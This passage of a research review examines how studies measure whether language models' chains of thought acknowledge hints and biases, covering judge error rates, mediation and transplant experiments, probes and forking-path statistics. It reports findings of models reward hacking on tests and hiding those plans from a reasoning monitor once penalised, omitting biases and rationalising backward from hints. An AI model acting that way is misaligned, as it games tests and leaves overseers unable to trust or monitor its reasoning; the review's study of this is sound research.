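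The judge also affected which models looked best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 under the pipeline, at 98.9%, and seventh under Sonnet, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The two rankings correlated at 0.67 (interval 0.16 to 0.90) and were more similar for the best and worst models than for those in the middle. Seed-1.6-Flash came last under both.

Comparisons between conditions may depend less on the choice of judge than rates or rankings do. Gema and colleagues had two language models from different companies judge every transcript. For all 15 models tested, the second judge found more cases where the model stated a decision to follow the preference, and it ranked some models differently. But it reproduced the main findings, including the difference between preferences in the user's message and those that come through a tool. If a judge is equally strict in both conditions,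 its strictness changes both rates, so it is less likely to reverse the difference between them.

### Checking judges against people

When two judges disagree, we need an independent standard to tell which is wrong. Zaman and Srivastava labeled 100 influenced cases by hand and compared their labels with those of gpt-oss-20b, the judge in their main experiments. The judge was right in 80% of cases, but only 36% of the acknowledgments it reported were real (its precision), and it found 31% of the real ones (its recall).

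These percentages imply that 16 of the 100 chains of thought acknowledged the hint and that the judge found 5 of them. A judge that always answered "no acknowledgment" would have been right 84% of the time, so accuracy is a weak measure of a judge when acknowledgments are rare.

Arcuschin and colleagues had two team members label 100 responses, and the two agreed with a kappa of 0.74. GPT-5-mini, the judge in the main experiments, had a kappa of 0.67 with their consensus, and GPT-4.1-mini, the best of eight models tested, had 0.79. GPT-5-mini made errors on 10% of the responses the two people were confident about and 33% of those they were less sure about.

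The published figures from both studies are detailed enough to reconstruct the counts:

| Judge | Study | Real acknowledgments found | False acknowledgments reported | Omission rate by people | Omission rate by judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Zaman and Srivastava | 5 of 16 | 9 of 84 | 84% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | Zaman and Srivastava | 4 of 16 | 1 of 84 | 84% | 95% |
| GPT-5-mini | Arcuschin and colleagues | 33 of 36 | 13 of 64 | 64% | 54% |
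| GPT-4.1-mini | Arcuschin and colleagues | 34 of 36 | 8 of 64 | 64% | 58% |

GPT-4o was more accurate than gpt-oss-20b, at 87%, but it overstated the omission rate by 11 points. gpt-oss-20b came within 2 points because its two kinds of error nearly canceled out. A judge can therefore estimate the overall rate well while mislabeling individual cases, which matters when researchers study only the cases labeled unverbalized. Zaman and Srivastava checked for this by repeating two of their analyses on chains of thought that contained no words from the hint, and their conclusions held.

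GPT-5-mini erred in the other direction, reporting too many acknowledgments. This would lead Arcuschin and colleagues to discard some real unverbalized biases, but it makes those that remain more credible. In their study, a bias could count as unverbalized even if the model cited the attribute as a factor in up to 30% of the responses in which the decision changed. Claude Sonnet 4, which preferred applicants from minority religions, cited religion as a factor in 12.4% of such responses. The exact threshold made little difference for most attributes, because models usually cited an attribute either very often or hardly ever.

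### How judge errors create false omissions

Sensitivity and specificity describe a judge's errors. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of real acknowledgments that the judge finds. Specificity is the share of real omissions that it labels as omissions.

Suppose a hint influences 1,000 answers and the model acknowledges it in 900 of them. The judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%:

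| What the chain of thought does | Cases | Judged acknowledged | Judged omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges the hint | 900 | 720 | 180 |
| Omits the hint | 100 | 5 | 95 |
| Total | 1,000 | 725 | 275 |

The measured omission rate is 27.5%, although the true rate is 10%. Of the 275 apparent omissions, 180 are acknowledgments that the judge missed. When a model usually acknowledges hints, most of its apparent omissions can be the judge's errors, even if the judge is fairly good, because there are so many acknowledgments to miss.

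Researchers who know the judge's sensitivity and specificity can correct the measured rate:

true acknowledgment rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

The false alarm rate is 1 minus the specificity, or 0.05 here. The correction gives (0.725 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.90, which is the true rate.

The correction's accuracy depends on the accuracy of its inputs. Researchers would calculate an omission rate of about 4% if they thought the sensitivity was 75%, but about 16% if they thought it was 85%. Measuring a sensitivity of 80% to within 5 points takes about 250 chains of thought that actually acknowledge the hint. Zaman and Srivastava's sample contained 16, so the 95% interval for their judge's sensitivity runs from about 11% to 59%.

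Researchers also need to measure a judge's error rates separately for each type of hint. Gemma 3 4B, one of the models studied, switched to the professor's answer on 1,427 questions from a set of school science questions, and the judge found acknowledgments in 246 of them, or 17%. Correcting for the error rates from the hand-labeled sample raises this to about 32%. When the hint was an answer in a block of data, the judge found only 10 acknowledgments in 2,282 cases, and the same correction gives about −50%, which is impossible. The judge's false-alarm rate must have been far lower on these cases than in the hand-labeled sample.

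No correction helps if the judge performs at chance, because its sensitivity then equals its false alarm rate and the formula divides by zero. A correction also can't settle whether mention or dependence is the right standard. Researchers have to choose one before they label any cases, since the labels determine what counts as an error.

### When only a summary is available

The developers of several newer models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and recent GPT and Gemini models, show outsiders only a summary of the reasoning. A judge can then find an acknowledgment of the cue only if the summary includes it.

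In the example above, suppose the summary keeps 80% of the acknowledgments and never adds any. The judge still finds 80% of those that remain, so the combined sensitivity is 64%. The measured omission rate rises from 27.5% to about 42%, while the true rate is still 10%. Outside researchers can hire people to check the judge, but they can't check the summary without the original text.

Summaries may also remove some kinds of acknowledgment more than others. A brief remark about a professor is easier to cut than an argument built on the professor's opinion. Acknowledgment rates from summaries therefore can't be compared with rates from full reasoning, and a new model may seem less open than its predecessor only because its developer releases less text. The omission rate measured from summaries is still useful to a supervisor who also sees only summaries, but it doesn't measure how often the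 model's own reasoning leaves out the cue.

### When researchers know what the model did

Hint studies have to infer that a hint influenced the model from a change in its answer, and that the reasoning left the hint out from a judge's reading of it. The evidence is stronger when researchers already know what influenced the model or can observe the behavior directly.

Arcuschin and colleagues created such a test by instructing Gemma 3 27B to favor or disfavor applicants with certain attributes. They told the model to state the bias in its reasoning in half of the 80 tests and to keep it out in the other half. Their method detected 34 of the 40 hidden biases and correctly excluded all 40 stated ones. It missed six hidden biases because the judge mistook related words in ordinary financial reasoning for an acknowledgment of the bias. The test shows that a model can leave a bias out of its reasoning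 when instructed to and that the method usually detects this, but it can't show how often models do so without an instruction.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in the OpenAI study *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, trained a model on programming tasks where it could take shortcuts, such as making the tests pass without solving the problem. A second model read its reasoning for signs that it planned to do so. When the researchers penalized reasoning that revealed such plans, the model learned to keep cheating without showing it in its reasoning.

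Researchers can look for a shortcut in what the model does, without comparing answers to two versions of a prompt. They also know what changed, because the penalty discouraged the model from writing about shortcuts. Someone still has to judge whether the reasoning mentions the shortcut, and the model may have learned vaguer wording that a judge would miss. Whether the model omitted the shortcuts or described them vaguely, the penalty made them harder to find by reading the reasoning.

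This is closer to concealment than anything in the hint studies, since the omissions increased once mentioning the behavior was penalized. Training can cause this without the model intending to deceive, because penalizing reasoning that mentions shortcuts favors reasoning that leaves them out. Ordinary hint experiments don't include this penalty, so an unmentioned hint is much weaker evidence that the model is hiding something.

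## Does an unmentioned cue act through the written reasoning?

Covert steering means that an unmentioned hint changes the reasoning, which then leads to the hinted answer. The hint could instead affect the answer directly and leave the reasoning mostly unchanged.

In an example from Zaman and Srivastava that looks like covert steering, a model must say what kind of electrical path a computer needs to operate. Without a hint, the model reasons that the path must be complete and answers "closed." When a tag in the prompt marks "open" as correct, the model writes that the path must be "unobstructed" and concludes that it must be open. The reasoning doesn't mention the tag, and the step from "unobstructed" to "open" looks like an ordinary mistake. But the example can't show that the new reasoning produced the new answer, because the model might have answered "open" whatever reasoning it wrote.

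### Separating the two routes

Causal mediation analysis divides a cue's effect into a part that passes through a mediator, here the chain of thought, and a part that bypasses it. Because a chain of thought is text, researchers can attach reasoning written for one prompt to a different prompt and see what the model answers.

Let P(prompt, reasoning) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer after a particular prompt and chain of thought. "Hinted reasoning" is what the model wrote when the prompt contained the hint. The two effects, averaged over questions, are:

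natural direct effect = P(hinted prompt, unhinted reasoning) − P(unhinted prompt, unhinted reasoning)

natural indirect effect = P(unhinted prompt, hinted reasoning) − P(unhinted prompt, unhinted reasoning)

Suppose the professor's hint favors reflux, as in the earlier cough example, and the model gives these probabilities:

| Prompt | Reasoning | Probability of answering reflux |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | Written without the hint | 10% |
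| Hint | Written without the hint | 25% |
| No hint | Written with the hint | 55% |
| Hint | Written with the hint | 80% |

The direct effect is 25 − 10 = 15 points, the indirect effect is 55 − 10 = 45 points, and the total effect is 70 points. The remaining 10 points appear only when the hint and the reasoning it produced are both present, so the direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total.

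An unmentioned cue can act through the written reasoning only if the answer depends on that reasoning. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tested this dependence by joining the prompt from one decision to the first part of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different action. Across 396 such pairs, the model gave the action that matched the transplanted reasoning an average probability of 60% to 67%, and the action that matched the prompt only 13% to 17%. These ranges cover cuts at about 10%, 50% and 90% of the reasoning, so even a short opening had a strong influence. The prompt still mattered. At the 90% cut, the model's preferred action matched the reasoning in 69% of the mismatched pairs, compared with 98.5% when the prompt and reasoning pointed to the same action.

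### Results for three kinds of hint

Zaman and Srivastava measured both effects in three small models (Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3 8B) on three question sets. They then tested two larger models, Llama 3.3 70B and the reasoning model Qwen-3-32B, on two of the sets. They used the professor hint, a metadata tag that contains the option, and a black-square mark like the one in Redwood Research's test.

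With the professor hint, the small models showed a positive indirect effect on every set of questions, and all the 95% intervals excluded zero. The direct and indirect effects were often about the same size, though the direct effect was larger for Gemma on two sets and the indirect effect was larger for Llama 3 8B on two. The pattern was clearer for the other hints. The effects were mostly direct for metadata and mostly indirect for black squares. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that a metadata tag reveals the answer, which the model then justifies, whereas a subtler mark affects how the model thinks through the question.

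A simpler test points the same way. The researchers kept the hint in the prompt but replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer stays the same, the model didn't need the reasoning to reach it. On OpenbookQA, a set of elementary science questions, this changed the following shares of the answers that had followed a hint without acknowledgment:

| Model | Professor | Metadata | Black squares |
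|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 15% of 233 | 8% of 484 | 59% of 27 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30% of 54 | 36% of 36 | 54% of 39 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13% of 120 | 0.2% of 471 | 50% of 6 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 56% of 55 | 25% of 146 | 72% of 65 |

Reasoning mattered most for the black-square hint in all four models, although some of the samples for that hint are very small. Reasoning made almost no difference for Llama 3.3 70B with the metadata hint.

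The oddest result came from Qwen-3-32B, whose indirect effects with the metadata hint were negative on both sets of questions. Its hinted reasoning made the hinted answer less likely than its unhinted reasoning did. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that the reasoning may suppress such a hint. The effect can't be very large, because the hint always pointed to an option the model had not chosen, and that option started with less than a 50% probability. But Qwen still switched to the hinted answer on many questions, where the hint probably acted directly rather than through the reasoning. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, replacing the reasoning with dots changed none of 160 switched answers.

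If a hint changes a model's answer directly, the written reasoning may not support that answer, and a supervisor who reads it carefully could notice the mismatch. A hint that acts through the reasoning leaves no such mismatch, so the supervisor has to find a flaw in the argument itself.

Zaman and Srivastava also found that hinted reasoning lowered the combined probability of the other options, sometimes more clearly than it raised the probability of the hinted one. They treat this as a second way for reasoning to influence the answer, but the two results are largely the same measurement. Probabilities sum to 100%, so what the other options lose must go either to the hinted option or to text that names no option.

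A more serious problem is that the study focuses on responses that switched to the hinted answer. Suppose a hint toward reflux has no effect on the reasoning, but the reasoning happens to favor reflux in one run out of ten. If researchers select the cases where the unhinted run favored asthma and the hinted run favored reflux, transplanting the second chain of thought will push the model toward reflux, and they will find a positive indirect effect that the hint did not cause. Always picking the most probable next piece of text, as Zaman and Srivastava did, doesn't fully prevent this. Averaging over all questions, including those on which the model ignored the hint, would remove this bias.

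### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava argue that a chain of thought that omits a hint may be incomplete but not unfaithful. If so, other chains of thought for the same question should sometimes include the hint. They therefore sampled 128 responses per question and calculated faithful@k, the probability that at least one of k responses acknowledges the hint:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

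Here n is the number of responses that switched to the hinted answer, c is the number of those that acknowledge the hint, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If 40 responses switched and 4 of them acknowledge the hint, faithful@1 is 10% and faithful@16 is 88%.

With the professor hint, Gemma 3 4B reached nearly 90% at k = 16, while the other two small models stayed below 50%. With the metadata and black-squares hints, the small models' scores hardly rose. Qwen-3-32B's scores rose for all three hints.

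One objection is that taking more samples just gives researchers more chances to find a favorable one. Zaman and Srivastava recognize this problem and reply with three arguments. Their first is that a steady rise with k fits incomplete reporting but not random acknowledgment. But faithful@k has to rise whenever some responses acknowledge the hint and others don't, so this argument fails.

Different starting rates can explain why the professor curve rose steeply while the others stayed nearly flat. Their second argument treats this difference as evidence against random acknowledgment, which they say should produce similar curves for every hint. On the school science questions, Gemma's measured acknowledgment rates were 17% for the professor and 0.4% for the metadata. If responses were independent, 16 attempts would produce at least one acknowledgment 95% of the time for the professor and 7%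 for the metadata. The judge's false alarms also accumulate over repeated attempts. At the 11% rate in the hand-labeled sample, 16 responses that all omit the hint would produce at least one false acknowledgment 84% of the time.

The third argument is that the mediation results show unacknowledged hints affecting the answer through the written reasoning. This is separate evidence that helps counter the claim that the reasoning has no effect on the answer. But reasoning can affect an answer without accurately describing how the model reached it.

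The faithful@k metric shows that a model can acknowledge a hint on a question where it often doesn't. But a supervisor usually has only one response to read, and if that response doesn't mention the hint, faithful@k can't show whether it is incomplete or unfaithful.

Zaman and Srivastava were responding to papers such as *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), which advises against treating a chain of thought as a sufficient explanation without further checks. That paper recommends causal tests, including activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run of a model into another. Zaman and Srivastava also favor causal tests, and disagree with that paper mainly about how much it proves when a chain of thought omits a cue.

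### Moving partial reasoning into a hint-free prompt

Mediation analysis of whole chains of thought can't show where in the reasoning a hint takes effect. Macar and colleagues investigated this by transplanting partial chains:

1. They started with the 40 questions on which the professor hint had clearly changed the answers of DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B.
2. For each question, they picked by hand one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.
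3. They cut that chain after its first sentence, attached the sentence to the same question without the hint, and had the model continue 100 times.
4. They repeated this with a cut after every later sentence.

The new prompt contains no hint, so any increase in how often the model gives the hinted answer has to come from the transplanted sentences. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, an earlier post about the same experiments, illustrates that if the model gives the hinted answer 10% of the time on its own and 30% of the time after the first 8 of 30 sentences, those sentences have added 20 percentage points.

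The hinted answer usually became more common gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. This fits the account of nudged reasoning, in which the hint slightly biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall, how to phrase it, and whether to reconsider. The word "Wait," which often marks a change of mind in this model's reasoning, appeared 30% less often with the hint.

However, the gradual rise doesn't by itself show that the hint shaped the reasoning. An unhinted chain of thought that reached the same wrong answer might produce a similar curve, since its sentences would also add support for that answer. Hand-picking chains that don't mention the hint makes this harder to rule out. Suppose the model gives the hinted answer in 10 of 100 runs without the hint and 30 of 100 with it, and 20 of those 30 mention the professor. The other 10 are no more than the model would produce without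 the hint, so a chain chosen from them may not have been influenced by it. If 25 of the 30 didn't mention the professor, the hint would have to account for about 15 of them.

Two other findings connect the hint to the reasoning more directly. First, the drop in "Wait" appears across all the responses, not just the hand-picked ones. Second, according to the post, the sentences that most increased the model's chance of giving the hinted answer also tended to be the ones whose likelihood changed most when the hint was present. The transplant curves don't show this link, but the post mentions it only in a note and gives no figures.

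Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, used the same method and model with two kinds of misleading cue. One was a made-up clinical claim that supported a wrong option, and the other simply asserted that the option was correct. They studied 20 silent chains of thought for each kind, cutting every four sentences and sampling 30 continuations at each cut:

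| Cue | Point at which the cue's answer reached 50% (median) | Average probability of the cue's answer along the chain (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up clinical claim | 35% of the way through | 56% |
| Bare assertion of the answer | 72% of the way through | 24% |

The made-up claim seems to affect the reasoning early, and the bare assertion nearer the conclusion. A professor hint is also an assertion, so this result suggests that its influence may come later than it would if the hint nudged the reasoning steadily. But Linzmayer and Elhadad did not compare these results with chains of thought written without a cue, and they note that the late rise may partly reflect when the model ordinarily commits to an answer.

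Transplants may also underestimate a cue's influence. In a separate experiment about blackmail, Macar and colleagues found that sentences written by hand or taken from other contexts usually had little effect, because the model often ignored or corrected them. Replacement sentences that the model generated at that point had much larger effects. Hinted reasoning may similarly seem out of place after an unhinted question, leading the model to correct it more often than usual.

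The evidence for gradual nudging therefore comes from one 14-billion-parameter model and a few dozen selected chains of thought. It shows that reasoning produced with a hint, but never mentioning it, can lead the model to the hinted answer when placed in a prompt without the hint. How often this happens in ordinary responses is unknown.

### Evidence from inside the network

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, looked for traces of a hint in the internal activity of three small open-weight models. They trained probes (programs that predict something from a network's activity) on responses containing no words that referred to the hint. At the end of the reasoning, the probes identified the hinted option at least 86% of the time in Qwen-3-8B and Gemma 3 4B, and less often but well above chance in Llama 3.1 8B.

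The probes detected the hint in the model's activity even when the model had not followed it, so detecting it doesn't show that it affected the answer. They were accurate at the beginning of the reasoning, near chance in the middle and accurate again toward the end, which suggests the model returns to the hint as it prepares to answer. But a probe reads the activity at only one point in the text, and the model can still draw on earlier words in the prompt, so the hint could influence the middle of the reasoning without the probe detecting it.

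Other probes, applied before the model had written any reasoning, predicted whether it would switch to the hinted answer. They did about as well as GPT-5 nano, a language model that read the finished chain of thought. The model may have already settled on the answer and then written a justification, or the probes may have detected that it was unsure of the answer and therefore easy to sway.

Changing a model's internal activity gives stronger evidence than reading it. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested models on hiring decisions. When they added realistic details, such as a company description or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates were up to 12 percentage points higher for Black and female applicants. Neither keyword searches nor a review by GPT-4o found any mention of race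 or gender in the models' reasoning. Claude 4 Sonnet didn't mention them even for the 63 résumés on which its decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, though some of those changes may have been due to chance.

The researchers then intervened in four open-weight models:

1. They recorded the network's average activity on texts about Black applicants and on texts about white applicants.
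2. They treated the difference between the averages as the direction in which the network represents race, and found a direction for gender in the same way.
3. While the model evaluated real résumés, they moved its activity along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups.

The intervention reduced the differences in interview rates to less than 2.5 points in every case, and usually to less than 1. The directions came from a separate set of artificial texts, but the intervention also worked when the only clue to race was membership in a college's alumni group. Scores on general exam questions fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, so the intervention didn't simply disable the models.

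This is good evidence that internal representations of race and gender contributed to the decisions. But the researchers changed activity throughout the network and at every point in the text, which would block both the direct route to the decision and the route through the written reasoning. They also checked for omissions in commercial models and intervened in open-weight ones, so they did not trace an unmentioned bias from start to finish in a single model.

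In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers traced how a hint affected one step of a model's reasoning. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a calculation that involved the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't easily work out, and suggested a final answer of 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backward from 4 and reported the cosine as 0.8. When the researchers suppressed the internal signals for "4," "5" or division by 5, the model moved away from 0.8.

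Here the suggested answer produced the reasoning, although the reasoning reads as if it led to the answer. An indirect effect therefore doesn't rule out rationalization. If the model wrote "the cosine is 0.8" to justify an answer of 4, that sentence would still lead it to 4 in a prompt without the hint. Mediation analysis can show that the text affects the answer, but not whether the model had settled on the answer before writing it.

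Anthropic cautions that its method captures only part of the computation, even for short prompts, and that some of what it finds may be an artifact of the tools. Researchers needed several hours to understand each example. The cosine case shows that a model can reason backward from a hint, but one chosen example doesn't show how often models do so.

### The missing step in priming research

Researchers studying old-age priming had no comparable way to isolate the steps they proposed between reading words about old age and walking more slowly. To run a transplant experiment, they would have had to copy the activated stereotype of old people into someone who had never seen the words and then time that person's walk.

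Psychologists can instead measure a proposed intermediate step and test statistically whether it accounts for the effect. For example, they could ask participants how readily they thought of slowness and check whether those who thought of it more readily walked more slowly. But tired people might both think of slowness and walk slowly, even if neither caused the other.

Mediation studies of language models can have the same weakness. Macar and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B's decisions on eight résumés when the applicant's name suggested a Black woman or a white man. In a regression, the kinds of sentences in the reasoning accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference in decisions, and this mediation was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés. This is evidence that much of the bias passes through the reasoning, but the model might also have leaned toward rejection first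 and then justified it by writing, for example, that the applicant was too senior for the job.

Researchers can go beyond the correlation by regenerating a language model's reasoning from just before a sentence and checking whether the decision changes. Macar and colleagues also ran this test, and found that similar sentences tended to shift decisions in the same direction across many responses. This is an advantage over priming research, but it applies only to the steps that researchers manipulate.

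### Influence without an intent to hide

*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* argues that a model may leave out a hint simply because mentioning it seldom helps solve the problem. According to the post, models often mention the hint when they reconsider, in sentences that begin with "Wait." A hint that makes a model reconsider less often may therefore also make the model less likely to mention it.

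Transplant experiments can't distinguish this explanation from deliberate concealment, because the transplanted text would have the same effect either way. The difference is also hard to see by reading the reasoning. In the post's informal tests, weaker models asked to find the flaw in nudged reasoning found nothing wrong with it, and even leading models that could easily answer the question on their own often accepted the faulty argument.

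The post also argues that silent nudges can do only limited harm. To favor a sentence because it serves a hidden aim, a model has to recognize the connection without writing it down, which rules out schemes too complicated to work out without written reasoning. That protection weakens as models become able to compute more between one written word and the next.

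## Flexible analysis and selective reporting

Researchers who measure a cue's effect carefully can still reach a false conclusion if they decide how to analyze the results after seeing them. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) demonstrated this in *False-Positive Psychology* by deliberately testing for an impossible effect, that of a song on its listeners' birth dates. They had 20 students listen to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track and then asked for their birth dates. The data were real and the statistical test was standard, yet after an adjustment for the age of the students' fathers, those who had heard the Beatles were almost a year and a half younger than the others (p = 0.04).

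### How ordinary choices multiply false positives

To find out how easily such results arise, the same researchers simulated experiments in which no effect existed. Each simulated study began with 20 people per group, and they ran 15,000 simulations for each set of choices:

| What the researcher may do | Studies with a significant result (p < 0.05) |
|---|---|
| Run one planned test | 5% |
| Use either of two related outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% |
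| Add ten people per group if the first result is not significant | 7.7% |
| Control for gender, or test whether the effect differs by gender | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and report all of them or any two | 12.6% |
| Combine the first two choices | 14.4% |
| Combine the first three | 30.9% |
| Combine all four | 60.7% |

A stricter threshold still allows many false positives. With all four choices open, 21.5% of the studies reached p < 0.01. Repeated checking also raises the false-positive rate on its own. A researcher who starts with ten people per group, tests again each time one person is added to each group, and stops at significance or at 50 per group will get a false positive 22% of the time.

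Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) wrote that many researchers, themselves included, had readily admitted to dropping measures, conditions or participants to reach statistical significance. They said people had thought this was about as wrong as jaywalking, but simulations showed it was closer to robbing a bank.

The simulations show that flexible analysis can produce false positives, but they don't measure how common false positives are in psychology. Replication Index's *Estimating the False Discovery Risk of Psychology Science* (2022) notes that many later articles cited the 2011 paper as a sign that false positives are common in the field.

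### Forking paths without fishing

The simulated researcher runs several tests and reports the one that worked, which statisticians call fishing. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that a researcher who runs only one test can have the same problem. Let T(y; φ) be the result of a test on data y, where φ stands for all the choices behind it, such as whom to exclude and which groups to compare. The researcher can settle φ in three ways:

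- **Planned analysis:** fix φ before seeing the data and compute T(y; φ).
- **Fishing:** compute the test under many versions of φ and report the best result.
- **Forking paths:** look at the data, choose the φ that seems most sensible and compute one test, T(y; φ(y)).

In the "forking paths" problem, the researcher sees one data set and runs one analysis, so the analysis doesn't feel like a choice. But different data would have led to a different analysis, which could also have been significant. A p-value describes how often chance alone would produce a result at least this extreme, so it has to account for every analysis that could have produced one. Readers therefore need to know both how many analyses the researchers ran and what they would have done with other data (Gelman, 2016).

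Gelman and Loken's main example is a study in which women at peak fertility were three times as likely to wear red or pink. Beall and Tracy, who ran the study, replied that they had set out to test a specific hypothesis, and Gelman and Loken accept this. But a difference in only red or only pink would also have fitted the hypothesis. Beall and Tracy compared days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle with all other days. In the same year and the same journal, another team with a similar theory compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25. Beall and Tracy reported a difference among women overall, while the other team reported a difference between single and married women.

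Gelman and Loken add that multiple comparisons would matter much less if real differences were large, samples were large and measurements were precise. In studies of language models, forking paths can't plausibly create a 30-point rise in hinted answers across 498 questions, but they could create a 3-point bias or a difference between two kinds of hint.

### How many analyses a hint study allows

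A hint study involves at least eight decisions that reasonable researchers could make differently. One is the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks each piece of text.

| Decision | Reasonable options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Hint wording | Bare opinion, opinion with credentials, instruction to use the hint | 3 |
| Question set | Broad exam questions, graduate-level science | 2 |
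| Question filter | All questions, only those the model can usually answer | 2 |
| Baseline | One unhinted run, the average of several | 2 |
| Sampling temperature | 0, 0.7 | 2 |
| Judge | Word patterns, one language model, a panel | 3 |
| Threshold for acknowledgment | Any mention, a statement that the answer depended on the hint | 2 |
| Pooling | Count all cases together, average the rates for each hint | 2 |

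These options give 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 576 possible analyses, or 6,912 if the researcher may also choose which of 12 models to feature. Many of these analyses would give nearly the same answer, so there are fewer independent chances of a false positive than there are analyses. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) describes how choices of prompts, models, settings and metrics multiply in the same way, and notes that many of these choices have no principled default.

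Most of the options also take little effort to try. Another attempt at the walking experiment required another 30 students, but a researcher can test ten new prompts in an afternoon and report only one. *Prompt-Hacking* (2025) cites Morris, who considers failing to report the number of unsuccessful prompts a significant oversight for replication. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) simulates the extreme case, in which a researcher adjusts a language model's setup until the results support a claim that is false by construction in the test data.

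How much harm a choice can do depends on the claim it supports:

| Claim | Choices that could create it from nothing | Choices that mainly change its size |
|---|---|---|
| The cue changed answers | Selecting questions by the same runs that measure the effect, ignoring chance switches, testing many cues and reporting the significant ones | Wording, question set, temperature |
| The reasoning omitted the cue | An insensitive judge, a rule that rejects plain mentions | Wording, choice of model |
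| Some kinds of cue are omitted more than others | Grouping hints after seeing their rates, choice of judge, pooling | Question set, temperature |

A researcher who tries ten wordings of a hint and reports the most effective one has usually found a real effect of that wording, but it would be wrong to present it as the effect of a typical hint. By contrast, a researcher who tests 20 cues that do nothing has a 64% chance of getting at least one false positive at p < 0.05.

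Researchers also choose which text to search, though this choice is less obvious. Young used word matching to look for acknowledgments of the hint separately in the reasoning and in the final answer. The reasoning contained one about 87.5% of the time and the answer about 28.6%. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young labels this comparison exploratory but reads it as evidence that models suppress what they know about the hint. The instruction to "select exactly one answer" could explain the gap more simply, because a short final answer has little room to mention the hint.

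### Two hypotheses, four analyses each

In a multiverse analysis, researchers list the defensible versions of an analysis, run all of them and report all the results. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) groups this method with the closely related specification-curve analysis and describes both as ending in a joint statistical test of all the versions. If 570 of 576 analyses point the same way, the finding doesn't depend on a lucky choice, but if only half do, readers can see which decisions it depends on.

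A multiverse analysis can still omit choices that affect the results. *ForkSCOPE* describes a 2022 study in which Breznau and colleagues coded the choices that independent teams of analysts had made. The choices they could identify explained 2.6% of the variation in results, and 95.2% remained unexplained. A multiverse also gives every version of the analysis equal weight, although some may be better than others.

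Young published enough detail for a small multiverse analysis. One of the study's two hypotheses was that models would acknowledge subtle hints, such as the answer key in a block of data and the answer expected by the grader, less often than overt ones. The results with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge did not follow this pattern. Models were least likely to acknowledge the professor's opinion and their own supposed earlier answer, and most likely to acknowledge the two hints that involved breaking rules. Young called the hypothesis partially supported and proposed dividing the hints into social pressure and rule-breaking instead.

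Young is generous in calling the support "partial". Young says the hypothesis predicted the lowest rate for the earlier-answer hint, but lists that hint among the overt ones, which were supposed to have higher rates. Elsewhere in the paper, Young describes the pattern as the opposite of the prediction.

Combining the published rates in different ways shows how much depends on the judge. The pipeline is Young's combination of word patterns and a panel of models. Positive numbers support the hypothesis:

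| Hypothesis | Judge | All cases pooled | Average of hint rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: overt hints acknowledged more than subtle ones | Claude Sonnet 4 | −9 points | −18 points |
| Original | Pipeline | +16 points | +14 points |
| Later: rule-breaking acknowledged more than social pressure | Claude Sonnet 4 | +29 points | +34 points |
| Later | Pipeline | −6 points | +2 points |

The pipeline's results support the original hypothesis and give almost no support to its replacement. The reversal comes mostly from the professor hint, which models often mention without saying that it decided the answer. Someone who thinks acknowledgment requires such a statement has good reason to prefer Sonnet's results, and Young gave another reason for treating them as primary, which is that they can be compared with an earlier study. But a reader who saw only one judge's results would not know that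 the conclusion depended on the choice of judge.

The new division resembles the moderators that priming researchers proposed after a main effect failed to appear, because both turn a disappointing result into a more specific theory. Young suggests that models are reluctant to admit deferring to others, and that safety training encourages them to discuss rule violations. This is plausible, but other explanations would have been plausible too. Among any five hints, two will rank lowest and two highest, and a researcher who has already seen the results only has to find a label for each pair. If Young had named both pairs in advance, a random ordering would have had a 1 in 30 chance of matching the prediction.

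The resemblance has limits. Claims about moderators in priming research often relied on data from a few dozen people, so the differences themselves could be noise. The Sonnet rates come from 8,745 influenced cases, so sampling error can't explain a 29-point gap. It is still uncertain whether the labels are right, since each category contains only two hints. Testing new hints of both kinds could settle that. Young also reported the failed prediction and the results from both judges, which made this comparison possible.

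### A search designed to limit false positives

Arcuschin and colleagues faced a harder version of the problem. They wanted to discover biases that nobody had thought of, which means testing many attributes and expecting most of them to do nothing. Their automated search fixes most of the analysis in advance:

1. Software groups the applications for one task, such as loans, into ten clusters and picks three from each.
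2. A language model, OpenAI's o3, reads those 30 applications and proposes attributes that might sway a decision. It never sees the decisions of the model under test.
3. A second model edits each application to make one version that emphasizes the attribute and one that reduces or reverses it.
4. A third model rates samples of these pairs and discards attributes whose edits change something else that matters.
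5. The model under test decides on unedited applications. The search drops any attribute that it cites as a reason in more than 30% of them.
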